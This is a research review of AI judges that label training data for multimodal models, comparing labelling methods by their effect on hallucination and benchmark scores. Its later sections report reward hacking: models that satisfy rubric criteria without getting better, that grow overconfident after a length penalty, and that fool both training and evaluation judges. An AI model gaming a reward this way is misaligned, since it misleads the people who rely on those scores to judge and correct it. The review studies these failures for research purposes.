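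In VLFeedback, a set of pairs labelled by a model judge, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often.

Some of this may not be bias. The judges had flagged more than half of the original answers as hallucinated, and a hedged false claim is arguably a smaller mistake than a confident one. The VLFeedback responses also come from 12 different models, and the better models may hedge more.

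Liang and colleagues then replaced the judge's labels and kept the same responses and training settings. Their alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. Some of these features respond only to text, some only to images and some to both. The label goes to the response with the higher grounding score:

grounding score = shared features active for both response and image / shared features active for the response

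Models trained on these labels hallucinated less than models trained on the judge's labels, for all three base models and on all three benchmarks. However, this comparison replaces the judge rather than reducing its bias, so the new labels may have been better for reasons other than lower bias.

### RLAIF-V: claim-level labels

RLAIF-V provides the best multimodal test of the labelling method. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on labels from different sources, using the same amount of data each time. The table gives the share of image descriptions that mention an object not in the picture, as measured by Object HalBench.

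| Source of the labels | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, one overall score | 53.1% |
| GPT-4V ratings | 37.9% |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 20.6% |

The same 34B model was almost useless as a labeller when it gave overall scores, but very effective when it checked claims. A stronger labeller can't explain that difference, although labeller size also mattered. But claim checking used more compute and had a narrower goal than overall scoring.

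A judge's agreement with people didn't fully predict the training results. GPT-4V's labels matched human judgments slightly more often than OmniLMM's did, yet training on them led to more hallucination. One likely reason is that GPT-4V's labels were for responses from other models, while RLAIF-V's pairs came from the model being trained.

With the full method, which collects new responses and labels in each of four rounds, the hallucination rate fell to 10.5%. Human annotators found hallucinations in 44.5% of answers to a separate set of 146 questions, down from 67.1% before training, so the improvement doesn't just reflect a model judge's preference. When OmniLMM 12B labelled its own responses, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 19.4% to 4.5%, so the method doesn't need a stronger teacher.

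These results don't show which bias fell. Yu and colleagues had also balanced the pairs for length, which limits length bias in the data whatever the judge's preference. However, in tests by Xiong and colleagues, the RLAIF-V model scored lower than the original LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, a test of combined visual skills (26.7 versus 31.1), and on the perception part of the MME benchmark (1,363 versus 1,511). Training that only penalizes false claims may make a model careful but weaken its other abilities, although the model's score on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, rose by two points.

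### LLaVA-Critic: most of the gain without the critic

Xiong and colleagues used LLaVA-Critic to train LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, the critic compared them in all 20 ordered pairs, and the researchers trained the model on the best and worst responses with DPO. They did this for three rounds. In a second version, they used the untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B as the judge instead of the critic.

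| Benchmark | Before training | Trained with untrained judge | Trained with LLaVA-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 90.7 | 98.6 | 100.3 |
| LLaVA-Wilder | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| WildVision-Bench | 54.0 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| LiveBench | 77.1 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Video captions | 3.75 | 3.77 | 3.87 |
| MMHal-Bench | 3.19 | 3.79 | 3.91 |

On every benchmark except video captions, the untrained judge produced more than four-fifths of the gain. This is surprising because the untrained judge had agreed with people much less often than the critic had. Combining 20 comparisons should remove much of the position bias and random error, so even a weak judge might reliably separate the best response from the worst.

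A less favourable explanation is that the untrained judge and the benchmarks' own judges give high scores to the same kinds of answers. The evaluation particularly favours LLaVA-Critic, because its training data included the grading prompts of four of these six benchmarks, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the target. Those benchmarks use GPT models as judges, so a model that learned to score well with LLaVA-Critic would also score well with them, whether or not the judges' shared preferences were sound.

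Scores changed much less on tests with fixed answers. Training the older LLaVA-1.5-7B with the critic raised its WildVision-Bench score from 20.4 to 29.2, but its score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, went from 64.3 to 64.1, and its MMStar score went from 33.3 to 34.2. The model's chat scores therefore rose without much change in its ability to answer questions about images. Large gains on the fixed-answer tests were unlikely because the training prompts were meant to improve conversation.

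### rDPO: rubrics and the choice of pairs

Yu, Hong and colleagues compared two ways of choosing preference pairs for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which they also used as the judge. The model wrote 32 responses to each prompt. Outcome-based filtering sorts these responses by whether the final answer is correct, while rubric-based filtering uses the judge's score on each criterion.

| Training | AI2D (diagrams) | ChartQA (charts) | M3CoT (reasoning) | Average |
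|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| Outcome-based filtering | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| Rubric-based filtering | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

Checking only the final answer leaves little room for length or informativeness bias, yet it produced the worst model. An unbiased label can still be too coarse for training. For example, a response that misreads the chart but reaches the right answer is marked correct.

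The experiment doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because no run had the 30B judge choose pairs without a rubric. The frontier models that wrote the rubrics may have supplied knowledge that the judge lacked, so the gain of 1.55 points could come from those stronger models.

The selection rules also affected the results. In a larger experiment on the researchers' own benchmark, the full method scored 61.01 and the original model 59.48. The score was 58.36 without the rule that the preferred response must do well on the essential criteria and the rejected one must fail some of them. It was 59.34 without the limit on how often each response could appear, and 59.27 with a single round of training. The judge and rubrics were the same in these runs, so changing how the developers used the verdicts eliminated the whole gain over the original model.

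The study also reports a larger gain of 8.65 points, but the baseline for that gain is the original model with an instruction to be concise, which lowered its score to 52.36. The trained model also had to be concise, so its higher score didn't come from writing more.

### Auto-Rubric as Reward: rubric or judge?

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* used reinforcement learning to train FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. For each prompt, the generator makes two images and the judge picks one. The chosen image receives a reward of 1 and the other receives −0.1. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, using a learned rubric, the generator's score rose from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval and from 83.84 to 85.76 on DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts.

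An appendix gives the results for the same judges without a rubric.

| Training judge | GenEval, no rubric → rubric | DPG-Bench, no rubric → rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.72 → 0.74 | 84.67 → 85.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 84.97 → 85.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 → 0.80 | 85.02 → 85.76 |

With Gemini as the judge, the rubric accounted for 0.03 of the 0.14-point gain on GenEval and about two-fifths of the gain on DPG-Bench. On GenEval, replacing Qwen with Gemini helped more than adding a rubric to either. Rubrics contributed more in training a different generator, Bagel, whose GenEval score rose from 0.82 to 0.87 with Gemini alone and to 0.92 with Gemini and the rubric.

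Lower position bias probably doesn't explain the rubric's share. The ordinary learned rubric had barely reduced that bias, and both images come from the same generator, so the generator can't learn position as a habit. The criteria don't obviously explain it either. Gemini's published rubric covers lighting, texture, anatomy and similar qualities, but has no criterion for whether the requested objects appear in the right number, which is part of what GenEval tests.

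The final evaluation is more independent than LLaVA-Critic's because GenEval uses an object detector. For image editing, GPT-5 was both a training judge and the evaluator on GEdit-Bench. If this overlap had inflated the results, the model trained with GPT-5 should have scored highest, but it scored 7.72 and the model trained with Gemini scored 7.85.

### Meeting the rubric without getting better

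A model can also exploit a judge that applies its rubric correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate this problem from ordinary judging errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models checked the results:

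exploitation rate = weight of newly met criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly met criteria

A criterion is newly met if the training judge accepts it now but didn't 25 steps earlier. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the exploitation rate on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o mini, the weaker judge, peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving and reached 0.316. Only the judge differed between these runs, so this is good evidence that a more accurate judge produces a better model. GPT-4o mini's errors were partly systematic, since it wrongly accepted criteria more often than it wrongly rejected them.

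But training with the better judge didn't improve the answers in every respect. Frontier judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Length bias can't easily explain why the judges preferred the original model's answers without the rubric, because those answers were shorter.

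The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. As training went on, the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. rDPO's rubrics have a similar imbalance because all their weights are positive, but its rules for selecting pairs limit how far a model can exploit it. AlphaGRPO's image rewards showed a milder gap, with the trained model leading by about 17 points on the reward but only 10 in human comparisons.

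*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring a random selection of the criteria during training, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list but can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. Better reference answers may also help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, cites an experiment in which rubrics written without reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 32.0, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with them.

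### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Suppose a developer does remove a judge's length bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that the trained model may then exploit something else. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on a reward model's scores, with a penalty for length:

new reward = original reward − λ × number of tokens / 100

With λ at 4 or 8, the answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect appeared without the penalty, so the attempt to remove one bias caused both.

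Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed collection of responses, such as an ordinary judge benchmark, can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The trained model writes new kinds of responses, and the judge may have faults that appear only on those responses. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out that the problem had moved.

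Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on scores from a panel of judges still inherit the biases those judges share. Discarding the responses on which judges disagree most can also remove cases in which only one judge noticed a safety problem.

Benchmark accuracy can also underestimate a judge's value for training. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench but produced better models when used for training. It also describes models that learned to fool both the training judge and the stronger judge meant to evaluate them.

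Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on responses from at least two models after optimization, and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. Developers of multimodal judges could also count the visual details in the responses that the image doesn't support.
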